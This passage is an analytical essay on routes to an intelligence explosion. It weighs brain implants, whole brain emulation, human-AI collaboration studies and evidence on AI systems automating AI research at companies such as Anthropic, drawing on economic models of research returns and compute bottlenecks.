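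But the link doesn't help her understand what she finds. If a long proof appears in her mind, she still has to follow it line by line, about as fast as he can read it. The link also doesn't tell her what to ask for. Much of the value of knowing a lot is that relevant facts come to mind unprompted, as when a chemist sees a failed reaction and remembers an odd result from an unrelated field. A link that only retrieves what she asks for can't do this, however fast it is.

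To get that benefit, she would need a library program that follows her work and offers the right paper without being asked. But the program would have to understand the problem well enough to pick out what is relevant, so it would be doing some of her thinking. Her colleague could run the same program and have it show the paper on his screen.

### If the machine does the thinking

Kurzweil's extended neocortex would reason as well as remember. If the brain has to take part in every step, it limits how fast the brain and machine can work together. If it doesn't, the machine does most of the work, and it is hard to see what the human part contributes to the intelligence explosion.

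Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps. The computer needs a thousandth of a second per step, and a person needs one second for each step she takes part in.

| Steps that need the person | Time with the present computer | Time with a computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1,001 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 10 | 11 seconds | 10 seconds |
| None | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |

Amdahl's law applies here too, with the brain as the part that can't speed up. In the top row, making the computer a thousand times faster saves one second out of about 17 minutes. Even if all their discoveries go into building better computers, the brain and computer together hardly get any faster. The bottom row does contain an explosive cycle, but no human takes part in it.

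Tesla Mag reports that a Neuralink patient who can't speak can think the words "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an AI agent carries it out on his computer. This benefits him, but the agent does the work by itself and would do it equally well for anyone who spoke the same order.

The best answer to the dilemma is that human judgement could be very valuable at a few points. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to attack a problem, only one works, and the computer needs a week to try each. Trying them in random order would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. A scientist with good judgement might narrow the list to ten, which would cut the search to five or six weeks and make it about 90 times faster. Her choice contains fewer than 7 bits of information, so at 10 bits a second she could send it in less than a second.

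So a slow brain can still matter a great deal, despite the 10-bit estimate. But the same example weakens the case for an implant, because if seven bits are enough, the scientist can just type her ten suggestions. Her judgement makes every round about 90 times faster than it would be without her, but it doesn't improve when the computer does, so it can't make each round faster than the last. Only improvements in the computer can do that. Once the computer can narrow the list to ten by itself, she no longer speeds up the research unless she can narrow the list further. She might still decide what the research is for, but that would steer progress rather than accelerate it.

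A defender of merging could object that the dilemma treats brain and machine as separate systems, whereas a real merger would leave no clear boundary between them. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain, which think as one, so we don't credit a solved problem to either half. An artificial addition with as many connections might join in the same way. It would have to work at the speed of neurons, but the combined brain might think better, even if no faster, just as a chimpanzee with a human-sized brain would presumably gain more than speed.

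This is the most promising form of the merger thesis, and the dilemma doesn't refute it. But it needs roughly 200 million connections that both read and write, and Neuralink's present implant has 1,024 electrodes. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, getting from a thousand to 200 million would take about 130 years. Progress may well speed up, perhaps with methods that don't use electrodes. But the artificial part would also keep growing while the living part stayed the same size. Kurzweil expects the non-biological part to do nearly all of the thinking eventually. He regards the result as still human, but better machines would then be driving the cycle.

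### Copying a mind into software

The brain no longer limits the machine if it becomes software too. Whole brain emulation means reproducing a particular brain in software closely enough that the software thinks as that person does. It is the most complete form of merging, because no living tissue remains. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divide the task into three parts.

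- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so the first volunteers would probably be people who had just died.
- **Modelling.** Software traces each neuron through the slices and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. Researchers then have to add equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how each synapse changes with learning.
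- **Running.** A computer works through the equations step by step, and a simulated or robotic body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

Someone could copy a mind into software without understanding how intelligence works, just as someone can photocopy a book in a language they can't read. But they would need to know which details of the brain matter, which is still an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a fairly simple model of every neuron and synapse would take about 10^18 calculations a second, which the largest supercomputers can now do. If the chemistry inside the cells also matters, it could take 10^25, ten million times as many.

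### Why copies would close the cycle

Every biological route is limited by the time it takes to raise and train a scientist. An emulation of a trained scientist could start work the day it was copied. With enough hardware, a laboratory could run a thousand copies of its best researcher, or run one copy a thousand times faster, completing a 25-year career in about nine days.

Emulations could also test improvements to themselves much faster. Testing a gene edit requires hundreds of volunteers and years of waiting for side effects. Researchers could copy an emulation, change one copy, give both the same problems and compare the answers. Because the copies start out identical, chance variation would be far less likely to hide a small effect. If the emulations ran at high speed, years of side effects might appear within days. The altered copy might be a person who suffers if the experiment goes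 wrong, which is a serious reason to do such research carefully.

Emulations are also more likely than enhanced people to meet the research production function's threshold for an explosion. Enhanced people would probably fall far short of the enhancement return (θ) of 3.1 that they would need. Emulations depend on computer chips instead. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles at the same price, the same budget can run roughly twice as many emulated researchers, so θ is about 1 on the scale of transistor counts. Difficulty (β) is only about 0.2 on that scale, so a θ of 1 is well above the threshold and growth would accelerate. Solomonoff's series of ever-shorter doublings relies on the same feedback.

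This assumes that emulations could do all the work of chip research. They would still have to wait for experiments and for new chip factories, which take years to build, but each round could be much shorter than a human generation. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson argues that an economy of emulated workers might double in size every month or so, because factories could make more workers as quickly as they make computers. That estimate is very speculative, but it comes from someone who rejects the idea of one machine suddenly outgrowing the world.

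### How far emulation has got

In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The next adult animal with a complete brain map was the fruit fly. The FlyWire project published that map in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses. The project had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare the wiring with what the cells did. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger than the mapped piece, and a human brain is more than a million times larger.

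Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's map into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They used the same simple equation for every neuron and relied on the wiring to determine how activity spread. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video in which such a model directed a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed. Separate software computed the leg movements, so the brain model mostly selected the behaviour. As far as anyone knows, the model also can't learn, so calling it an uploaded fly would be an overstatement.

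The worm is a good reason for caution, because biologists have had its wiring diagram, or connectome, for forty years and nobody has yet produced an emulation that behaves like a worm in every respect. A connectome leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as how strong each synapse is and how chemicals released across the brain change what the neurons do. Mapping a larger brain won't supply these details.

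The other difficulty is size. From the worm in 1986 to the fly in 2024, the largest complete map grew about 460-fold, doubling every 4.3 years. A map of a human brain is another 19 doublings away, so at the same pace the first would arrive around 2107. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the pace has probably picked up since software took over most of the tracing that people used to do by hand. But even if the map took half that time, researchers would still have to do the modelling.

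## People working with AI tools

Researchers worked with computers through a screen and a keyboard long before anyone could control one through electrodes in the brain. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would soon cooperate so closely that the partnership would think as no human brain ever had.

In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider kept a log of his working hours. He spent about 85 percent of the time he counted as thinking on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into a common form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He proposed that people set the goals, suggest the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the clerical work in between.

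By Amdahl's law, a computer that did 85 percent of a researcher's work instantly would make her 6.7 times as fast. Spreadsheets and search engines have since made most of Licklider's chores nearly instant, but scientists show no sign of making discoveries 6.7 times as fast. Licklider studied only himself, so his 85 percent figure may not apply to other researchers, though he feared it did. Researchers also use the time they save to attempt larger analyses, which bring new chores, such as cleaning a data set with millions of rows.

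### Using tools to build better tools

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) treated a thinker as a trained person together with her tools, language and methods. To do long division, for example, she needs paper, a good way of writing numbers, a procedure and some years of school. Engelbart doubted that limited intelligence held people back. He expected large gains from improving their tools, language, methods and training, and planned to make those gains build on one another.

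His plan had three stages:

1. A team of four to six programmers builds tools that help with its own programming.
2. The team uses these tools to build the next ones, starting with whatever brings the quickest gain.
3. One group goes on making tools for the toolmakers, while another turns the results into products for everyone else.

He started with programmers partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, and partly because better programming would speed up his own research. He described the toolmakers' part of the programme as "lifting itself by the bootstraps".

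A tool can improve itself once and then stop improving. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run, is an example. If a new compiler makes programs run 20 percent faster, its author can use it to compile itself, and it will then run faster too. But it still produces the same code as before, so compiling it again brings no further gain. For the gains to continue, each tool has to make its users better at designing the next one.

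Engelbart's laboratory in California used its own system to develop that system, and during the 1960s it invented the mouse and early forms of windows and shared-screen conferencing. Engelbart later called these inventions "secondary derivatives" of his larger plan. The laboratory lost its funding and many of its staff in the 1970s, so it tested the idea only briefly.

Chip designers have worked with software tools for decades. Engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor by hand in 1971. The largest chips now have more than 100 billion transistors, and an engineer who drew one every second would need over 3,000 years to finish. Software now draws them, running on chips that earlier software helped design. Yet the number of transistors on a chip grew no faster as the software improved, even though the industry kept adding researchers. Computer-aided design made modern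 chips possible, but its benefits went into keeping up as the problem got harder. It also could not make factories faster to build.

### When a pair beats the better partner

Adding a person to a machine doesn't help if the machine does the job better alone, as chess players learned over about twenty years.

Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match in which both men could consult a computer, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to a better method of deciding which computer to consult and when to trust it.

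Chess programs then got much stronger. The change is hard to date exactly, but by the late 2010s a person could add very little to a top program, and overruling it was usually a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days before each move, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

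The averages combine very different results. The pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. An earlier study described in the review found both results with an AI that was equally accurate at two tasks. The last column is calculated by assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently.

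| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

A person and an AI could together have judged 88 percent of the hotel reviews correctly if the person had always known which of them to believe. The actual pairs did worse than the AI alone because people who can't spot a fake review also can't tell when the AI has misjudged one. Explaining the AI's answers to people, or telling them how confident it was, made no significant difference across the experiments.

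Human-AI pairs did 0.27 standard deviations worse on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. They did 0.19 better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though with only 34 results this could be chance. Research includes both kinds of task. The experiments also left out problems that neither partner could attempt alone, and some research problems may be of that kind.

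Nearly all of these experiments used AI systems that newer ones have surpassed, so the size of the average loss is weak evidence of how well a scientist would do working with AI in 2026. But the reason for the loss probably still applies. As AI becomes better than people at more tasks, more tasks resemble spotting fake reviews, where a person does best by accepting the machine's answer.

### What happened to programmers

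Programmers have used AI tools more heavily than people in almost any other profession, and Engelbart wanted to help them first. The results changed quickly between 2025 and 2026.

The research organisation METR (2026) describes two trials with experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 programmers took 19 percent longer on average with AI (margin of error 2 to 39 percent). They had believed that AI made them 20 percent faster. The blogger Dubach considers this gap the most important finding, and it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

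METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. Those who had also taken part in the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4 percent faster. Both margins of error included zero effect. METR calls the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason, and AI would probably have helped most with those tasks. The slowdown of 2025 is therefore out of date, but the second trial doesn't establish how large the speedup is.

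*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to approve) per engineer within a year. Ten months later the average had risen 2.09-fold. After adjusting for other changes at the company, the paper estimates that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant, although those methods tend to understate an effect that grows with practice.

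The extra pull requests were larger than the old ones, so the developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a review with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing, and the share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse. Thin reviews are common elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 percent of the pull requests AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without commenting.

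### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of the stages between a pull request and a product for more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The figures show the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

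| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may not have found them yet.

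They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI output can replace that work, is very low, at 0.25. In a simplified model with only two stages, coding and human checking, that are equally important at the start, doubling the amount of code raises finished output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited supply, raises it by about 26 percent. The estimate could change if newer AI systems write code that needs less checking, and the data don't measure the quality of the software. But measuring only lines of code would have greatly overestimated the gain in finished output.

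### What happened to scientists

The largest study of AI in science found a similar gap between individual scientists and science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, using a language model trained to identify the papers that had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

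To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that maps papers by subject, placing similar ones close together. A batch of papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less of the map than a batch that didn't. Papers that built on AI research also engaged with one another 22 percent less. The likely reason is that AI needs data, so scientists use it on subjects that already have plenty.

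The reported gains to individual scientists are probably overestimates. Ambitious scientists with good funding may adopt new methods sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but that comparison can't remove every difference between them. Scientists are also partly competing for citations. If they all used AI, they couldn't all get 4.84 times as many citations unless reference lists grew to match.

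The evidence of narrowing is also weaker than it sounds. The comparison shows that AI papers cluster together, but it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and most of them used methods older than today's language models. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to combine ideas in newer ways and to have more impact, especially when scientists adapt the AI to their field.

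If AI does draw scientists towards the same subjects, it lowers λ, which measures how much progress rises with research effort. With a λ of 0.5, three times as much research produces only 1.7 times as much progress. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the science journalist Requarth quotes a comparison with a road where a tollbooth slows traffic. Adding lanes before the tollbooth doesn't get anyone home sooner. For a biologist, the tollbooth might be a clinical trial or peer review.

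### Whether users lose skill

If people lose skills by relying on AI, the loss will later offset some of the gain. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors weren't assigned at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop.

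Randomised trials show that learners are at risk as well. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. These students solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam that nobody could use it for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one.

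Losing a skill matters little if a machine is always available and better at it, as calculators are at long division. It matters when people have to check the machine's work, as the company's reviewers did, because a reviewer who has never written such code is less likely to see what is wrong with it. People may also need skill to benefit from AI at all. *Who is using AI to code* (2026), which used data up to 2024, found that AI made senior programmers more productive but brought no clear benefit to beginners. For the tools of 2025 and 2026, He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority, so newer systems may have removed this difference.

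### Whether the tools can close the cycle

The 30 percent rise in releases is about as large as the gain in research output that the Olympiad data suggest for one standard deviation of IQ. It averages about 7 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, more than the 5.3 percent a year that would keep technology growing at its historical rate with a fixed number of researchers. No drug, gene or implant has produced a measured gain nearly as large.

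But this is the most favourable reading of the numbers. They come from software, where experiments are quick and cheap, and from people who chose to adopt the tools. If we count how much people use new apps instead of the number of releases, the gain is zero. Seven percent a year would also have to continue for decades, and to rise if progress is to accelerate, while the human stages take up a growing share of the remaining time. The gains are also getting more expensive. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

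Engelbart's plan has its best chance at the companies that make AI, since their programmers use AI to write the next AI. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if a line of code is still worth what it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree, and that assumption is a big one when programmers no longer have to type each line. Even if he is right, the cycle would run away only if the improved AI brought the next doubling sooner.

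People limit how long that could go on. If a researcher's own judgement takes up 15 percent of the original time, as in Licklider's log, no assistant can make her more than 6.7 times as fast. A company can get past that limit only by handing over the judgement too, as the software company began to do when AI took over its code reviews. Licklider expected this eventually. He thought machines would one day outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking, and that their partnership with people would be temporary. An Air Force study group's estimate left about 15 years for the partnership, but Licklider wrote that it might last 10 years or 500.

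## AI systems that do AI research

AI companies could get past the limits of human researchers by having AI do the research on its own successors. They have already begun, and this is the only version of Good's cycle that can be observed as it happens. AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, the results go into the next model, and that model does more of the work.

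It is also easier to close than a biological cycle, because each round produces a researcher. A company that has trained a better model can put it to work on the next one at once and, as with emulated minds, run as many copies as its chips allow. Companies release new models every few months, so dozens of rounds fit into one human generation. The number of copies is already large. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

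People often call this cycle recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set the term aside because its definitions conflict. They ask instead whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. This is a better test, since companies have been adding people and chips so fast that progress might have sped up even without feedback.

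### What the companies measure

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. It divides the company's work on its models into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how automated each is on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without a human. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

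In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic admits that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company has also kept the list of tasks and the individual ratings private, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment.

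The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and without supervision, but sped up nothing else, then by Amdahl's law research would go only 1.35 times as fast. So the index is consistent with Anthropic's other finding from the same season, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

Estimates differ on how much faster people would have to work to double that pace. Anthropic estimated in the spring of 2026 that doubling it would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that requirement at about a 40-fold speedup of human labour and offers fivefold as its own guess. Under Amdahl's law, the two figures differ only over whether human labour takes up 51 or 63 percent of the process. Nobody has measured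 that percentage well, and a small error in it greatly changes the forecast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review, which is part of the remainder, has become the constraint inside the company, as it did at the software firm that He and colleagues studied.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. This milestone describes how hard a task the system can handle and, like Anthropic's index, can't be converted into a rate of progress.

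CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to release. The evidence behind the companies' own judgements can also be thin. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

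METR had much more direct evidence later in the year. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on extensive access to the company. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it. Better access alone may therefore not be enough to determine how much AI speeds up its own development.

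### The returns to software research

Economists have tried to use past progress to work out whether the cycle would keep accelerating. Most of their models depend on the returns to software research, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles.

Suppose AI already does all the research, and the returns are exactly 1. Doubling total research makes the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, but twice as many researchers finish it in the same time, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If the returns are 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as efficient. Four times as many AI researchers then do twice as much work, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the returns are below 1, each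 doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows. In the research production function, the returns for software are λ/β, since copying makes θ equal to 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated returns between 1 and 4 by comparing how fast software efficiency and software research grew in several fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made a new estimate and collected others. The table's last column is calculated from the returns, assuming that AI does all the research.

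| Software | Returns | Range | Second doubling of total research, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13.5 months |
| AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 11.4 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 10 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 6.5 months |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so the data can't show whether the cycle would speed up or slow down. How far the returns exceed 1 also matters, because infinitely many doublings would take a little over two years at 1.89 but about 21 years at 1.07. In the slower case, something the model leaves out would very probably intervene before the 21 years were up.

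### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

These returns leave out every input to research except researchers. But AI researchers also need chips for experiments, because it is hard to know whether a new training method works without training a model with it. If thinking can't replace experiments, ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips will spend most of their time waiting to use them.

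In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for the answer in how companies spend money. They estimated staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for a total of 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have bought far more computing power per researcher as a result.

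One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power at 2.58. Any value above 1 means that more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, so an intelligence explosion driven by software would at least be possible.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A researcher who wants to improve the largest models may have to test ideas on models of nearly that size, and the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient software doesn't remove this constraint, because the company also uses it to train its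 largest model, so an experiment that keeps up with that model still takes the same share of the company's chips.

If the second result is right, the cycle runs away only when ideas get easier to find as AI advances. In that case, human researchers alone would have been enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data aren't good enough to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio that one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Their count of experiments per company therefore never changes, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of its research and development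 computing power going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

Companies can also get around the shortage by running smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand of them in place of one full-size experiment. People already work this way. If more intelligent AI systems could learn more from smaller experiments than people can, the limit would keep rising, as Yudkowsky predicts for faster thinkers in his reply to Chollet. The company would then benefit from having better researchers as well as more of them.

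### Tadepalli's two conditions

In standard models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. So he divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

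An intelligence explosion needs AI both to learn more research tasks and to become cheaper to run. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and its chips can run AI that does as much work as another 1,000. If the AI learned every remaining task overnight but became no cheaper to run, the laboratory would still have at most 2,000 researchers' worth of work. If instead the AI became a million times cheaper but could do only 90 percent of the tasks, the human researchers would all move to the other 10 percent, which would limit the pace of research. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, research would go at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli assumes a substitutability of 0.61, which puts the ceiling at about 370 times, but he acknowledges that nobody has estimated the true value.

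He compares each kind of progress with the growth of research staff at the leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, which gives the returns of 1.07 in the table.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research that only people could do before. He attributes 46 percent of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power. The result is a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. It would still be about 1.35 if tasks could not substitute for one another at all. But the 60 percent estimate comes from only 15 test tasks longer than four hours,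 and METR's tasks are tidier than real research.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with values picked at random from ranges he took from the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, AI became capable fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough.

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that crossed the threshold, given the ranges Tadepalli chose. As he says, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest progress did.

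The choice of ranges matters a lot because the main estimate is close to the threshold. Tadepalli averages four measurements of efficiency progress and gives one of them half the weight. With equal weights, the returns would be 0.92 instead of 1.07, and progress would slow down. If he counted computing power for experiments as a research input, the returns would be about 0.8. If he left out the lowest measurement, which is far below the rest, they would be above 1.07. It is reasonable to conclude that recent efficiency progress has been close to what an explosion would need.

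The model also omits two things that could matter more than any of the ranges. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the 49 percent is too high if Whitfill and Wu's second result is right. It also leaves out AI that becomes better than the best people at choosing what to research, and counts such an AI only as a more efficient one, which could make the 49 percent too low. The model doesn't cover research without any people, because it always leaves some tasks to them.

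### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI results on many tests into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for progress to accelerate by itself. Since companies introduced coding agents, the observed gain has been about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, gains of 15 percent would multiply productivity by about 4, and gains of 9 percent by about 2.4.

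So the cycle was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026, although Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback has been getting stronger. The true figure could be lower than 9 percent, because that number comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

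Even if the feedback crossed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by almost half, and then further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Other improvements have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast. A company in the middle of a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

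An acceleration could also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and progress on these tasks may be enough to speed up AI research. Medicine and most of the economy depend on abilities that are harder to test, and these might improve much more slowly. AI companies would then see explosive gains in software efficiency, while other people saw only modest changes in technology.

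*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, forecasts a century of progress in less than ten years, even if the cycle of AI improving AI doesn't sustain itself. They base this on an expected speedup in the growth of the world's total research effort. They say that effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. Companies train new models with about 4.5 times as much computing power each year, and better methods make that power several times more effective. AI's growth hardly affects the total while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but once AI does about as much as people, the total starts to grow nearly as fast as AI does.

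Under the research production function with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a century of progress at the historical rate would fit into roughly ten years if total research effort grew about 2.2-fold every year. AI is growing faster than that now. But it would have to do every kind of research, including research that is delayed by waiting for patients or particle colliders, and the growth would have to last. Much of the current growth comes from companies buying more chips every year, which they can't do indefinitely. The faster progress would end when the money or electricity ran out, unless the feedback had become strong enough by then to sustain it.

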